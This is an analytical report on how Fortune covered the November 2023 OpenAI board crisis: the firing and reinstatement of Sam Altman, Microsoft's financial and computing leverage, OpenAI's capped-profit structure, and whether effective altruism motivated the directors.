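# Fortune's coverage of the OpenAI board crisis, November 2023

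## The six days of the crisis and how Fortune reported them

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Wednesday he had his job back, and most of the directors who had fired him were gone. The American business magazine Fortune covered the crisis from the first afternoon, publishing an average of eight pieces a day. Its writers attributed the crisis to OpenAI's money and corporate structure, the influence of a movement called effective altruism, and the directors' own blunders. At the time, the directors were still declining to say what Altman had done.

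Altman, Elon Musk and several others founded OpenAI as a charity in 2015. Its mission was to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) safely and for everyone's benefit. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Donations could not cover the cost of training large models, so in 2019 the charity added a capped-profit company, whose investors could earn no more than a fixed multiple of their investment. The charity kept control. In a Fortune feature, Maria Aspan (2023) described a nonprofit board overseeing a for-profit arm backed by Microsoft and venture capital firms. Microsoft had committed $13 billion but had no seat on the board, which could dismiss the chief executive without consulting investors.

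Some of the directors had ties to effective altruism (EA), as Paolo Confino noted in *OpenAI's meltdown* (2023). EA is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, and part of it prioritizes catastrophic risk from AI.

### From the firing to the return

OpenAI's board had six members. Three were cofounders of the company: Altman; Greg Brockman, who was OpenAI's president and the board's chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research institute in Washington; and the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. Sutskever and the three outsiders fired Altman, as the newsletter Read Max recounts. Brockman said they had not involved him.

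OpenAI announced the decision in a blog post around midday in California. The directors wrote that they had concluded, after a "deliberative review process", that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They gave no example. Kylie Robison (2023) reported in *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO* that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, would take over as interim chief executive. The announcement also removed Brockman as chairman but kept him on as an employee. The blog mjtsai (2023) reproduced that passage the same day in *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI*. Brockman resigned within hours. Microsoft's shares fell 1.7%, which took nearly $47 billion off its market value.

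By Saturday a campaign to reverse the decision was under way, which Alexei Oreskovic (2023) tracked in *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup*. Investors planned to threaten lawsuits and to have Microsoft hold back computing power. The directors agreed "in principle" to resign and bring Altman back, then wavered as a 5 p.m. deadline passed. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the firing had nothing to do with malfeasance or the company's financial, business, safety or security practices, and blamed a "breakdown in communication between Sam and the board". Altman and Brockman were already pitching a new company to investors.

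On Sunday Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's headquarters to negotiate. Murati and other executives wanted the directors to resign as part of any deal, and the talks stalled over this demand. *Race to reinstate Sam Altman as OpenAI CEO reaches impasse* (Chang, Ludlow and colleagues, 2023), a Bloomberg story that Fortune republished, described a deadlock over the board's membership and role. That night Sutskever told staff that Altman would not return and that Emmett Shear, cofounder of the video streaming site Twitch, would be interim chief executive. Shear was OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. Around midnight in California, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella announced that he had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team.

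On Monday, the staff threatened in an open letter to quit and follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him and Brockman. They wrote that the directors "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI". Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, three days after voting to fire Altman, and wrote on X that he "deeply regrets" his part in it. His reversal explains why some writers that day referred to four remaining directors and others to three holding out.

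Counts of the signatures differ too. Late on Monday morning, Alyson Shontell (2023) reported in *The OpenAI saga is far from over* that more than 500 of about 700 employees had signed. Axios' *OpenAI's drama has two likely endings. Microsoft will like either one* (2023) put the figure at roughly 745 of about 770. By the end of Monday, 747 of 770 employees, or 97%, had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), which relied on people with direct knowledge. The later figures are the ones to use. Besides loyalty, employees had a financial interest in the outcome, because they were partway through a tender offer, an arranged sale of their stakes to outside investors, at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

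The settlement came late on Tuesday 21 November in California, early Wednesday on the East Coast. In *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO*, Nicholas Gordon (2023) quoted the company's announcement of an agreement in principle. Altman would return under a "new initial board" chaired by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined the board, and D'Angelo stayed on. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left, and neither Altman nor Brockman regained his board seat. Shear, after about 72 hours in the post, wrote that he was "deeply pleased".

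### Who wrote what

Fortune's *OpenAI* tag lists 48 items dated 17 to 22 November that, judging by their headlines, are about the crisis. Two are dated Friday, seven Saturday and seven Sunday. Fifteen are from Monday, the day of the staff letter, twelve from Tuesday and five from Wednesday. The technology desk published 32 of the 48, and ten were newsletters.

Steve Mollman wrote seven articles, more than anyone else, including profiles of Murati and Sutskever and *OpenAI investors are pushing for Sam Altman's return* (2023). Robison covered three of the turning points, starting with the firing. Her story on Shear's appointment came out just before midnight Eastern time on Sunday, and *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella hires ousted OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (Robison, 2023) followed four hours later. On Monday afternoon, Confino explained the affair to newcomers in a question-and-answer article.

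Jeremy Kahn, the magazine's AI editor, has only one article under Fortune's *OpenAI* tag from those six days. *In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI* (Kahn, 2023), published on Sunday morning, argued that Microsoft's cash and computing power gave it more sway over OpenAI than its lack of a board seat suggested. A colleague quoted a long passage of the argument in her newsletter the next day. Fortune's *Sam Altman* tag has nothing by Kahn from 21 to 27 November. The OpenAI list omits Jeff John Roberts's newsletter on effective altruism, so it could also be missing a second piece by Kahn.

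The headline and date on a Fortune article are poor evidence of what Fortune's staff knew at the time, because some articles were changed after publication. Oreskovic's article is dated 7:18 p.m. on Saturday but includes Sunday's talks, because he kept adding to it. One of Mollman's articles is listed under 19 November in Fortune's *OpenAI* tag with a headline about Altman's reinstatement, which happened three days later. Editors evidently rewrote that headline afterwards.

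Coverage in Fortune's newsletters varied with their readership. Term Sheet, the newsletter for dealmakers, covered the investors' predicament on Monday and Tuesday. David Meyer wrote about the crisis in Data Sheet, the technology newsletter, beginning on Monday with *OpenAI implosion provides high drama* (2023). In Fortune Crypto, Roberts (2023) opened *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism* by noting the coincidence that another startup led by a man named Sam, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had imploded the previous November. On the leadership desk, Lila MacLellan listed governance missteps from which other boards could learn, and Phil Wahba advised OpenAI's customers on planning for the risk of a staff walkout.

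Four of the 48 items came from news agencies. Bloomberg supplied two, one on Friday's resignations and one on Sunday's impasse. The Associated Press covered Brockman's complaint that the directors had gone rogue, and Reuters covered the lessons that European advocates of regulation drew from the crisis.

Sage Lazzaro wrote Tuesday afternoon's issue of Eye on AI, the weekly newsletter that Kahn coauthors. *Upended overnight, the red-hot generative AI market is suddenly up for grabs* (Lazzaro, 2023) argued that the crisis had opened the market for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) to OpenAI's rivals, whether or not Altman went back. More than 100 OpenAI customers had contacted Anthropic, a rival that former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021. Others had approached the startup Cohere, or were thinking of using Meta's Llama 2 model or moving from Microsoft's cloud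 to Amazon's or Google's. One customer, Charlie Dolan of DSQ Solutions, had told Business Insider that he picked OpenAI for "its perceived stability". Cohere and Adept were also trying to recruit OpenAI's staff, Marc Benioff of Salesforce was publicly courting its researchers, and Google DeepMind was receiving more résumés.

This is decent evidence that there was alarm, but weak evidence that the market had changed. Customers who contacted a competitor during the crisis had not necessarily left OpenAI, and Lazzaro had no count of those who had. The recruiting drive depended on employees carrying out their threat to quit, and the settlement that same night gave them most of what they had demanded.

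Lazzaro was more original on Microsoft. Many commentators had declared it the winner; the technology analyst Ben Thompson wrote that one could say it had "just acquired OpenAI for $0". She argued instead that Microsoft had enjoyed the rewards of a partnership at little risk and would now have to carry the whole enterprise itself, under closer scrutiny from competition authorities. The weekend had also shown how exposed it had been to a board it did not control. She thought that Nadella sounded like a man in crisis mode and that Altman's move to Microsoft was not yet final.

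Her colleagues disagreed about this. On Monday Shontell had warned that part of Microsoft's investment could become a sunk cost, while Rachyl Jones wrote in a headline under Fortune's *OpenAI* tag that Nadella had added $63 billion in market value with a "poker move for the ages". Meyer's Wednesday newsletter was titled *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft* (2023). Timing explains part of the disagreement, since Meyer wrote after Altman's return, when Microsoft no longer had to build a second OpenAI in-house.

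### What Fortune found and what it passed on

For the negotiations themselves Fortune leaned heavily on other newsrooms, and its writers generally said so. The table gives the main borrowings.

| What Fortune reported | Original outlet | Fortune writer |
|---|---|---|
| A memo from Jason Kwon, chief strategy officer, "optimistic" about Altman's return | The Information | Kahn, Oreskovic |
| More than 100 customers contacting Anthropic | The Information | Lazzaro |
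| Talks at headquarters on Sunday | Bloomberg | Oreskovic |
| Altman's search for backers for a chip company | Bloomberg | Confino |
| Lightcap's memo | Axios | Oreskovic |
| Microsoft's one minute of warning before the firing became public | Axios | Confino |
| Altman and Brockman's pitch for a new company | The New York Times | Oreskovic |
| The directors' wavering on Saturday | The Verge | Oreskovic |

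Fortune's repetition of a claim does not confirm it. Semafor reported that Microsoft had so far handed over only a fraction of the money it had promised. Kahn repeated this on Sunday morning, crediting Semafor, and by that night *OpenAI names Twitch cofounder Emmett Shear new interim CEO* (Robison, 2023) had repeated it with the word "reportedly". All three accounts rested on Semafor's reporting.

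Fortune's own discoveries were mostly about money and ownership. According to documents seen by the magazine and cited by Kahn, OpenAI lost $540 million in 2022 on revenue of less than $30 million. In *How OpenAI's unusual governance structure backfired*, Monday's issue of Term Sheet, Jessica Mathews (2023) used a map of the corporate structure from late 2022. It showed that the charity had full governance rights over the company in which staff and investors held their stakes. She also saw investment materials from earlier in 2023, which contained nothing like a "key man" clause, a term that protects investors if a crucial executive leaves. These documents predate the crisis, so nobody wrote them to influence the dispute over Altman. An OpenAI investor told her anonymously that the investors had not known what was coming.

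Later on Monday, Mathews (2023) reported in *OpenAI's venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table* that some investors were still exploring a suit against the directors, according to two people with direct knowledge. Forbes had reported the idea over the weekend. Mathews added that investors had not dropped it after Microsoft hired Altman, though she could not establish what the suit would allege.

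Other exclusives had much weaker support. Shontell wrote that, as she understood it, one of the venture capital firms had helped draft the staff letter. If so, investors were partly behind the revolt, but she named neither the firm nor a source. Luisa Beltran (2023), in *OpenAI's investors are trying to bring Sam Altman back*, reported an unnamed venture capitalist's idea that someone might have orchestrated the firing to get OpenAI's corporate structure overturned. Beltran called it "just musing", and the investor supported it only by saying that Altman held no true equity in the company.

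## Money, computing power and the nonprofit structure: Jeremy Kahn's analysis

On Sunday morning, while the directors were still wavering over whether to take Altman back, Kahn wrote that Altman would probably have Satya Nadella to thank if he returned. The next day, Meyer told his readers that if they had time for only one article on the "debacle", it should be Kahn's. The article deserves the praise, but one of its calculations is wrong, and court records released since suggest that Microsoft influenced the board in a different way from the one Kahn put first.

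### The chain of companies

Kahn described OpenAI's structure as four layers. The charity, with its six directors, was at the top. It controlled a holding company through a limited liability company. The charity, the employees and the venture capital investors owned the holding company together, and the holding company owned most of the business itself. Microsoft was a minority investor in that business.

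Mathews placed Microsoft one level higher, among the owners of the holding company. Her map predated Microsoft's $10 billion investment of January 2023, so each description may have been correct when it was written.

The venture firms were worse off than Microsoft. They had bought their stakes in tender offers, as Mathews explained, and had neither board seats nor, apparently, the protection of a "key man" clause. Confino (2023), in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, reported that OpenAI's investors could not vote out the directors, as shareholders normally can, and that the directors had no duty to earn them a return. Karen Brenner of New York University's Stern School of Business told Confino that the board could "essentially take decisions unilaterally". She found it odd that a venture that needed so much capital gave its investors no voice.

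Kahn was only partly right that Microsoft's control "wasn't codified in any formal governance mechanism". The technology news site GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents from the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accuses OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission. According to an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, "Major Decisions" needed the approval of investors who had contributed a majority of the money, and Microsoft's $1 billion was 85% of the total. Microsoft alone could therefore block a merger, a dissolution or a change of structure. The memo's examples do not include dismissing the chief executive, and the directors clearly did not think they needed permission. Nadella heard about the firing 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did. The exhibits are a partial record because Musk's side selected them to support his case.

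Kahn and Mathews also wrote that no director could have a financial interest in OpenAI. That is stricter than the rule OpenAI (2019) published when it announced the capped-profit company. That rule allowed a minority of directors to hold stakes at any one time, but only directors without stakes could vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The current version of OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the arrangement since October 2025, so it does not show what the rule was in 2023.

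At least two of the six directors had a stake in OpenAI, which fits the 2019 rule and contradicts Fortune's version of it. In Reuters' *Former OpenAI executive Sutskever discloses nearly $7 billion stake in AI firm* (2026), Sutskever puts his stake at about $7 billion. He already held $4 billion in vested shares when he voted to fire Altman, according to TechYes' *Highlights musk v altman openai*. Brockman, the chairman until that day, agreed in court that his own stake was worth close to $30 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman*. Altman had told the Senate that he had no equity, as Fortune (2024) recalled. These holdings don't show why Sutskever changed sides on Monday. But one of the four people who fired Altman had billions of dollars that depended on the company's survival, and Fortune's readers would have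 assumed that he had nothing.

### What the cap allowed

OpenAI capped the earliest investors' returns at 100 times their investment and set lower multiples for later investors. Someone who invested $10 million under the 100-times cap could receive at most $1 billion. If their share of the profits would otherwise have been $1.5 billion, the remaining $500 million would go to the charity.

Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, wrote of the cap in a July 2019 email that GeekWire quotes, "I am not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She expected Microsoft to make its real money from Azure, its cloud computing service.

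Microsoft's own target, revealed at the trial in May 2026, was $92 billion on an investment of about $13 billion, or roughly seven times the money, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*, reported the other figures from David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk. Under the 2023 agreement, OpenAI had to make $275 billion before everyone reached their targets. Microsoft would get a third of that and the charity $6.08 billion, or 2.2%. Only then would the charity start to collect the surplus. The threshold was also set to rise, because the investors' targets were to grow by 20% a year from 2025, doubling in under four years.

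Nadella retorted in court that Musk's lawyer could just as well have written "zero" as 92, and Microsoft might indeed have lost everything. But Kahn wrote only that profits above the thresholds "revert to" the nonprofit, which gives little idea of how far off those thresholds were for a company that probably had yet to make a profit. OpenAI has since dropped the caps, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains, long before any profits exceeded them.

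### Could OpenAI have carried on without Microsoft?

OpenAI's soaring valuation came from tender offers, which brought the company no cash to pay its bills. Kahn called the valuation "just paper money". Only Microsoft had given the company significant cash directly.

Kahn put OpenAI's sales at about $80 million a month and thought they might reach $1 billion in 2023, ten times what the company had expected in January. In August, Chloe Taylor (2023) had reported in Fortune that OpenAI was on track to make $1 billion over the next year, a different period from calendar 2023. The loss of $540 million in 2022, on revenue of less than $30 million, is better supported. TheWrap's *OpenAI Reportedly Lost $540 Million Developing ChatGPT in 2022* confirms that The Information had reported the same loss.

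Kahn reasoned that OpenAI could stay in business only with Microsoft's ongoing help if its costs had grown "in line with revenues". Costs cannot literally have risen in line with revenues. In 2022 they were about $570 million (the loss plus the revenue), or $19 for every dollar of revenue. At that ratio, revenue of $1 billion would mean costs of $19 billion and a loss of $18 billion in a single year. Microsoft had committed $13 billion in total since 2019, and most of that had apparently not yet been paid.

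OpenAI did not need to spend nearly that much to lose money. Its costs only had to rise by about three quarters, from $570 million to just over $1 billion. That is easy to believe, because the company had projected staff costs of $500 million for 2023 while doubling its headcount to around 800, according to Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI training and inference costs could reach $7bn for 2024*. Kahn also cited a rough estimate from April that ChatGPT cost $700,000 a day to run, or about $255 million a year. Together, these two items come to about $755 million, not including the cost of training new models.

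Later figures give only a partial picture of OpenAI's finances in 2023. The Statesman's *Why OpenAI is losing billions while planning the world’s biggest IPO* gives annualized revenue of roughly $2 billion at the end of the year, which reflects the pace of sales at that point, not the year's total. The audited accounts Zitron describes in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* cover 2024 and 2025. The Financial Times verified the accounts, according to Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public*.

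| Year | Revenue | Costs | Costs per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (Kahn) | under $30 million | about $570 million | about $19 |
| 2023, if costs had kept pace with revenue | $1 billion | $19 billion | $19 |
| 2024 (Zitron) | $3.7 billion | $12.48 billion | $3.37 |
| 2025 (Zitron) | $13.07 billion | $34 billion | $2.60 |

Costs grew much more slowly than revenue, but the losses still became enormous. So OpenAI was very probably losing money in November 2023 and needed outside capital to keep growing. Whether it would have failed without Microsoft's next payment depends on how much cash it had, which Kahn did not know, and on whether the firms then bidding for employees' stakes at an $86 billion valuation would have invested in the company instead.

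Computing power was harder to replace. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the specialized chips that run large models, were scarce worldwide, and OpenAI had a very large user base to serve. Kahn concluded that it could not easily move to another cloud provider. It had moved from Amazon to Microsoft in 2016, but the 2019 deal gave Microsoft exclusive cloud rights, according to GeekWire. Microsoft also charged OpenAI far less than normal rates, Data Center Dynamics reported, so a move would have been expensive even if another provider had found the chips.

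OpenAI has remained dependent on Microsoft since the crisis. Its expenses to Microsoft were $17.2 billion in 2025, about half its total costs, according to Zitron. OpenAI has also listed this reliance as a risk in a document for investors, according to *OpenAI Flags Microsoft as a ‘Risk Factor’ Ahead of Potential IPO* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

### The deal as a "time bomb"

The founders created OpenAI because they feared that Google, which had bought the AI lab DeepMind in 2014, would monopolize AGI. But donations to the charity came to only $130.5 million, and Musk left without paying most of the $1 billion he had pledged. In 2019 Altman turned to Microsoft, another technology giant. Kahn wrote that from then on "the structure was basically a time bomb", because OpenAI now depended on a single company for most of its cash and computing power. Musk had made a similar complaint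 in 2020, when he tweeted that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

There is good evidence that Microsoft's money influenced OpenAI well before the crisis. According to GeekWire, Mira Murati's notes from 2022 recorded a $100 million revenue target as the goal people in the company cited most. She testified that Altman had told her Microsoft's continued investment depended on meeting it, and OpenAI expanded its sales operation in response. Nadella, who had no seat on OpenAI's board, texted Altman in January 2023 to ask when ChatGPT would start charging for subscriptions, and two weeks later he asked how many people had signed up.

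The metaphor fits the firing itself less well. Kahn offered no evidence that Microsoft's money had turned the directors against Altman. His argument explains why they failed to keep Altman out, but not why they fired him.

### How Microsoft moved the board

Kahn thought Nadella could threaten to cut off OpenAI's computing power and withhold the next payment until the directors restored Altman. OpenAI might have a legal case, but the damage would be done before it could get to court. Confino, too, called access to computing Microsoft's "even bigger trump card".

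The messages and testimony that GeekWire and Luciano-Adams describe don't show Nadella making this threat. Carrying it out would have hurt Microsoft too, since its Copilot products came out of the partnership. Nadella testified that he spent those days trying to assure customers that their services would continue, according to Courthouse News. However, the directors knew that OpenAI used Microsoft's data centers, and an unspoken threat would not appear in text messages.

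Nadella did offer jobs to OpenAI's team. On Saturday evening, hours before Kahn's article appeared, he sent Altman a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. The company's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and could file the papers on Monday morning. GeekWire reports that Microsoft estimated the cost of absorbing the team at about $25 billion, enough to match employees' pay and unvested stakes. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Nadella acknowledged an offer of up to $29 billion. Either figure is about twice what Microsoft had committed to OpenAI. Divided equally among 770 employees, $25 billion is more than $30 million each, though the real shares would have been very uneven.

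Helen Toner, one of the directors who fired Altman, told the court that this offer "changed the calculus for us". In testimony reported by Luciano-Adams, she said that it made the employees' threat to leave much more credible and gave Altman far more leverage to demand his job back. She was on the losing side and was speaking more than two years later, but she had firsthand knowledge of what influenced the directors. Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement and said that he wanted to stop the staff from leaving for competitors or starting a new company. Both accounts can be true, because an offer meant to protect Microsoft could still ruin the board's position.

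OpenAI employees were threatening to resign before Nadella announced his job offer. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of them had told Altman and Brockman they would resign. The tender offer gave them one reason to want the directors gone, because the buyers were threatening to withdraw unless Altman came back. It also made quitting costly, since employees who left risked losing any unvested part of their stakes. Microsoft's readiness to match those stakes removed much of that cost, which helps explain why the directors had to take the threat seriously.

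Kahn partly saw this, writing that the threat to the sale might give employees an incentive to leave, "or at least threaten to do so". But he treated it as leverage for the venture investors, and as weaker than the leverage Microsoft had through cash and computing power. A day later, when the job offer was public, the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine put the point better, in a passage quoted in Aspan (2023), *The OpenAI meltdown shows that when nonprofits and for-profits clash*. Levine wrote that the board could legally run OpenAI forever, but if everyone left to join Altman at Microsoft, "what is the point of continuing to control OpenAI?"

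Computing power probably still mattered indirectly, because a job at a new AI lab is worth much more if the employer already owns the data centers. The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* similarly credits both "investor-supplier Microsoft" and "an irreplaceable labor force".

### What the directors' departure proved

If the directors asked Altman to return and then resigned, Kahn wrote, "it will prove that Altman's structure failed". OpenAI would have shown that it could not take billions from a big technology company and stay free of its control. In the end, D'Angelo stayed on the board and the nonprofit kept its legal powers.

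Even if the whole board had resigned, that would have proved less than Kahn thought. Any board about to lose nearly all its employees is in trouble, whoever its investors are, so a resignation alone would not show whether the board had yielded to Microsoft or to the staff.

The messages about who should replace the directors are much better evidence for his conclusion. On Tuesday Altman asked Nadella whether one candidate would be acceptable, and Nadella replied "No". Scott gave someone a "strong strong no". GeekWire, which published the exchange, describes it as something close to a "shadow veto". Nadella acknowledged in court that he had rejected some names and approved others. He said he had proposed "mostly general business leaders" because he did not think the challenge was safety.

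Microsoft did not get everything it wanted. Smith considered Larry Summers "too risky", but Altman accepted him anyway. The outgoing directors technically appointed their successors, as Bret Taylor, the new chairman, testified. Still, Microsoft had no seat on the charity's board and was helping to decide who sat on it, which was the kind of influence the nonprofit structure existed to prevent.

Aspan drew a broader lesson, that the side with the money usually wins, and compared Microsoft to billionaires who threaten to stop donating to universities. She also included a counterpoint from Felix Salmon of Axios, that profits from Patagonia and Novo Nordisk support nonprofits without this sort of conflict. Salmon thought OpenAI was different because its charity and its business were pursuing mismatched goals. If so, a charity can control a profitable company as long as it doesn't need the company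 to do something investors don't want.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, Kahn's most prominent admirer, shifted the emphasis from Microsoft to everyone with a financial stake. In *No one person should be trusted here*, he called Kahn's article "brilliant" and said it would "merit endless rereading" if OpenAI ended up blowing up the world. In his retelling, employees and investors together "set to work to push out the board", which he summarized as the tail wagging the dog. His version is closer than Kahn's to what the trial evidence shows, although he wrote on the same Sunday and knew no more than Kahn did. Marcus added that the outcome threatened OpenAI's mission only if there was "any substance at all" to the directors' concerns, which they had not yet stated publicly.

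## Effective altruism and the motives of the board

Because the directors would not say what Altman had done, several Fortune writers looked for an explanation in the directors' beliefs. Two articles on Saturday 18 November presented the firing as a clash between people who wanted AI built fast and people who feared it. On Monday, Jeff John Roberts wrote about effective altruism. Kahn's analysis of Microsoft's money did not mention effective altruism, but it linked to both of Saturday's articles at the end.

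These explanations treat three claims as one: that some directors had ties to EA, that they feared AI could be catastrophic, and that this fear made them fire Altman. The ties are well documented, and so is the fear of at least some of the directors. Most of the evidence since then is against the third claim.

### Roberts's case against EA

Roberts thought OpenAI and Bankman-Fried's FTX shared a link to EA as well as a founder called Sam. He described EA as "a radical form of utilitarianism", the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. He wrote that talk of EA at FTX had been "flimflam to justify robbing people", but that OpenAI was "more complicated".

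The FTX and OpenAI cases are nearly opposites. FTX's chief executive professed EA and committed the fraud, whereas the OpenAI directors with EA ties dismissed their chief executive because they believed he had misled them.

Roberts named Toner and McCauley as directors with ties to EA but gave no details. Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board*, published the same day, described those ties. Open Philanthropy, a foundation devoted to EA, gave OpenAI at least $30 million in its early years. One of the foundation's executives, Holden Karnofsky, sat on OpenAI's board. He was married to a founder of Anthropic and resigned to avoid a conflict of interest. Toner, who took his seat, had worked at Open Philanthropy, and her research institute in Washington had started with a $55 million grant from the foundation. McCauley was on the board of Effective Ventures,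 a charity that incubates EA nonprofits and received more than $11 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022.

D'Angelo's connection was looser. He had worked at Facebook with Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, and sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company, Asana. But he had never explicitly identified with EA or the movement concerned about AI risk, according to a passage from the blog Astral Codex Ten preserved on the wiki page *Tasha McCauley*. Roberts was therefore right that two of the four people who fired Altman had clear ties to EA organizations.

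Roberts was unsure about Sutskever, who he thought had "a penchant for cult-like behavior". He cited two anecdotes from The Atlantic. At OpenAI's 2022 holiday party, Sutskever led employees in chanting "Feel the AGI!" He also commissioned a wooden effigy of an AI that does not do what people want, and set it on fire. The effigy suggests that Sutskever took the dangers of AI seriously, but the chant sounds more like impatience for AGI to arrive, and neither anecdote connects him to EA.

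Roberts also quoted Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. If this was "really some EA, decel, AI safety coup", Armstrong wrote, the board had "torched $80B of value" and investors would sue. "Decel" is slang for someone who wants to slow AI down. Armstrong did not say that it was a coup, and he had no apparent inside knowledge. The value soon came back, since the firing lasted only five days. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, an Associated Press story that Fortune republished, put OpenAI's value at $852 billion by May 2026 (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026).

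Roberts was more careful than the people he quoted. He wrote that it was "hard to know for sure" how much EA had contributed, which was the right judgment on 20 November. His headline, which called the crisis "another black eye" for the movement, is also defensible, because even a false accusation can damage a reputation.

### Accelerationists, doomers and Sutskever's fears

On Saturday afternoon, Lichtenberg and Ivanova (2023), in *Silicon Valley leaders are calling Sam Altman’s firing the biggest tech scandal*, compared the firing to Apple's loss of Steve Jobs in 1985. They then gave "one leading early theory" for it: the strain between OpenAI's charitable origins and its commercial power overlapped with a split in the industry between "accelerationists", who expect AI to bring enormous gains in productivity, and "doomers", who think it could threaten humanity's existence.

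The labels "doomer" and "accelerationist" fit the people badly. Lichtenberg and Ivanova's foremost doomer was Elon Musk, who by then had his own AI company. They put Altman with the accelerationists partly because he had said that week that he was "super excited" about AI. But he had also toured the world that year warning governments about its existential dangers, as Guest and Meaker (2023) recalled in the Wired article *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*. Lichtenberg and Ivanova also traced OpenAI's corporate structure to a "doomer-friendly philosophy", but Altman was largely responsible for designing that structure.

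Someone with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that Altman and the board clashed over the pace of development, how to commercialize products and the steps needed to reduce harm. Kevin Roose of The New York Times heard from current and former employees that Altman and Brockman "could be too aggressive" in starting new products. From these reports, Lichtenberg and Ivanova concluded only that it was "possible" that idealistic directors had fired Altman for straying from the mission.

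Mollman (2023) made a stronger claim in *Who is Ilya Sutskever*, writing that AI safety was "central to the leadership shakeup" and citing anonymous sources who had spoken to Bloomberg. Lichtenberg and Ivanova also relied on Bloomberg, so the two Fortune articles do not corroborate each other.

The profile drew mostly on Sutskever's public statements. He thought superintelligence, meaning AI that outmatches people, could arrive within ten years. In July he and his colleague Jan Leike announced a project to keep such systems under control, warning that they could lead to "human extinction". These statements are good evidence of what worried Sutskever, but Mollman had only Bloomberg's sources to connect that worry to his vote.

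A week later, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen asked on X, "what did Ilya see?", and Elon Musk replied that something had "scared Ilya enough to want to fire Sam". Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk warns ‘something scared’ OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever*, discussed these posts alongside a Reuters report that researchers had written to the board about a potentially dangerous AI. OpenAI had acknowledged to staff a project called Q*, which could reportedly ace basic math tests. Mollman did not claim that Q* caused the firing, and wrote that the reason was still a mystery.

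Aspan wrote on Tuesday that EA was "playing a supporting role" in the drama. Her only evidence was that some of the directors who fired Altman supported the movement, which again concerns their ties to it, not their motives. Outside Fortune, Understanding AI's writer openly assumed that all four directors "believed they were protecting humanity from future attacks by superhuman AI".

### What the directors gave as their reasons

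The directors never said they had fired Altman over safety. Their announcement questioned his candor, and on Sunday night all four signed a memo telling staff that his "lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company. Lightcap had already told employees that safety practices were not the reason. Shear wrote that he had checked before taking the job, and that the board "did not remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety". He added that he would not have accepted without the board's support for commercializing OpenAI's models. Lightcap and Shear both had employees to calm, however, and Shear's denial of a "specific" disagreement does not rule out a more general unease about safety.

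Toner first gave her side in December, in an interview with The Wall Street Journal that Robison (2023) summarized for Fortune in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*. Toner said the firing was about a lack of trust, not AI safety. On X she had written that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work". In the same article, Robison still offered EA as an explanation, describing it as tending toward caution about AGI and writing that this "appeared to be at the core of the clash".

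In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, which had reviewed 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. The firm found that the directors had acted because of a breakdown of trust, not out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI did not release the full report, and WilmerHale was working for the board that had replaced those directors.

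Toner gave a fuller account that May on the podcast The TED AI Show. She accused Altman of withholding information from the board, sometimes lying to it, and misinforming it about the company's safety processes. She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. The same month, she and McCauley wrote in The Economist that senior leaders had complained to the board of "a toxic culture of lying".

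The most detailed evidence comes from the seven-hour deposition Sutskever gave in Musk's lawsuit on 1 October 2025. Excerpts are on the forum LessWrong as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. The three outside directors had asked him for supporting screenshots, and he sent them a 52-page memo. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting his executives against one another. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever thought the right response was "termination". He had considered it for at least a year, but it had not been feasible until departures left the board with a majority that was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

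Sutskever had wanted Altman gone since at least late 2022, which answers much of Musk's question. A breakthrough in the autumn of 2023 cannot have been Sutskever's original reason.

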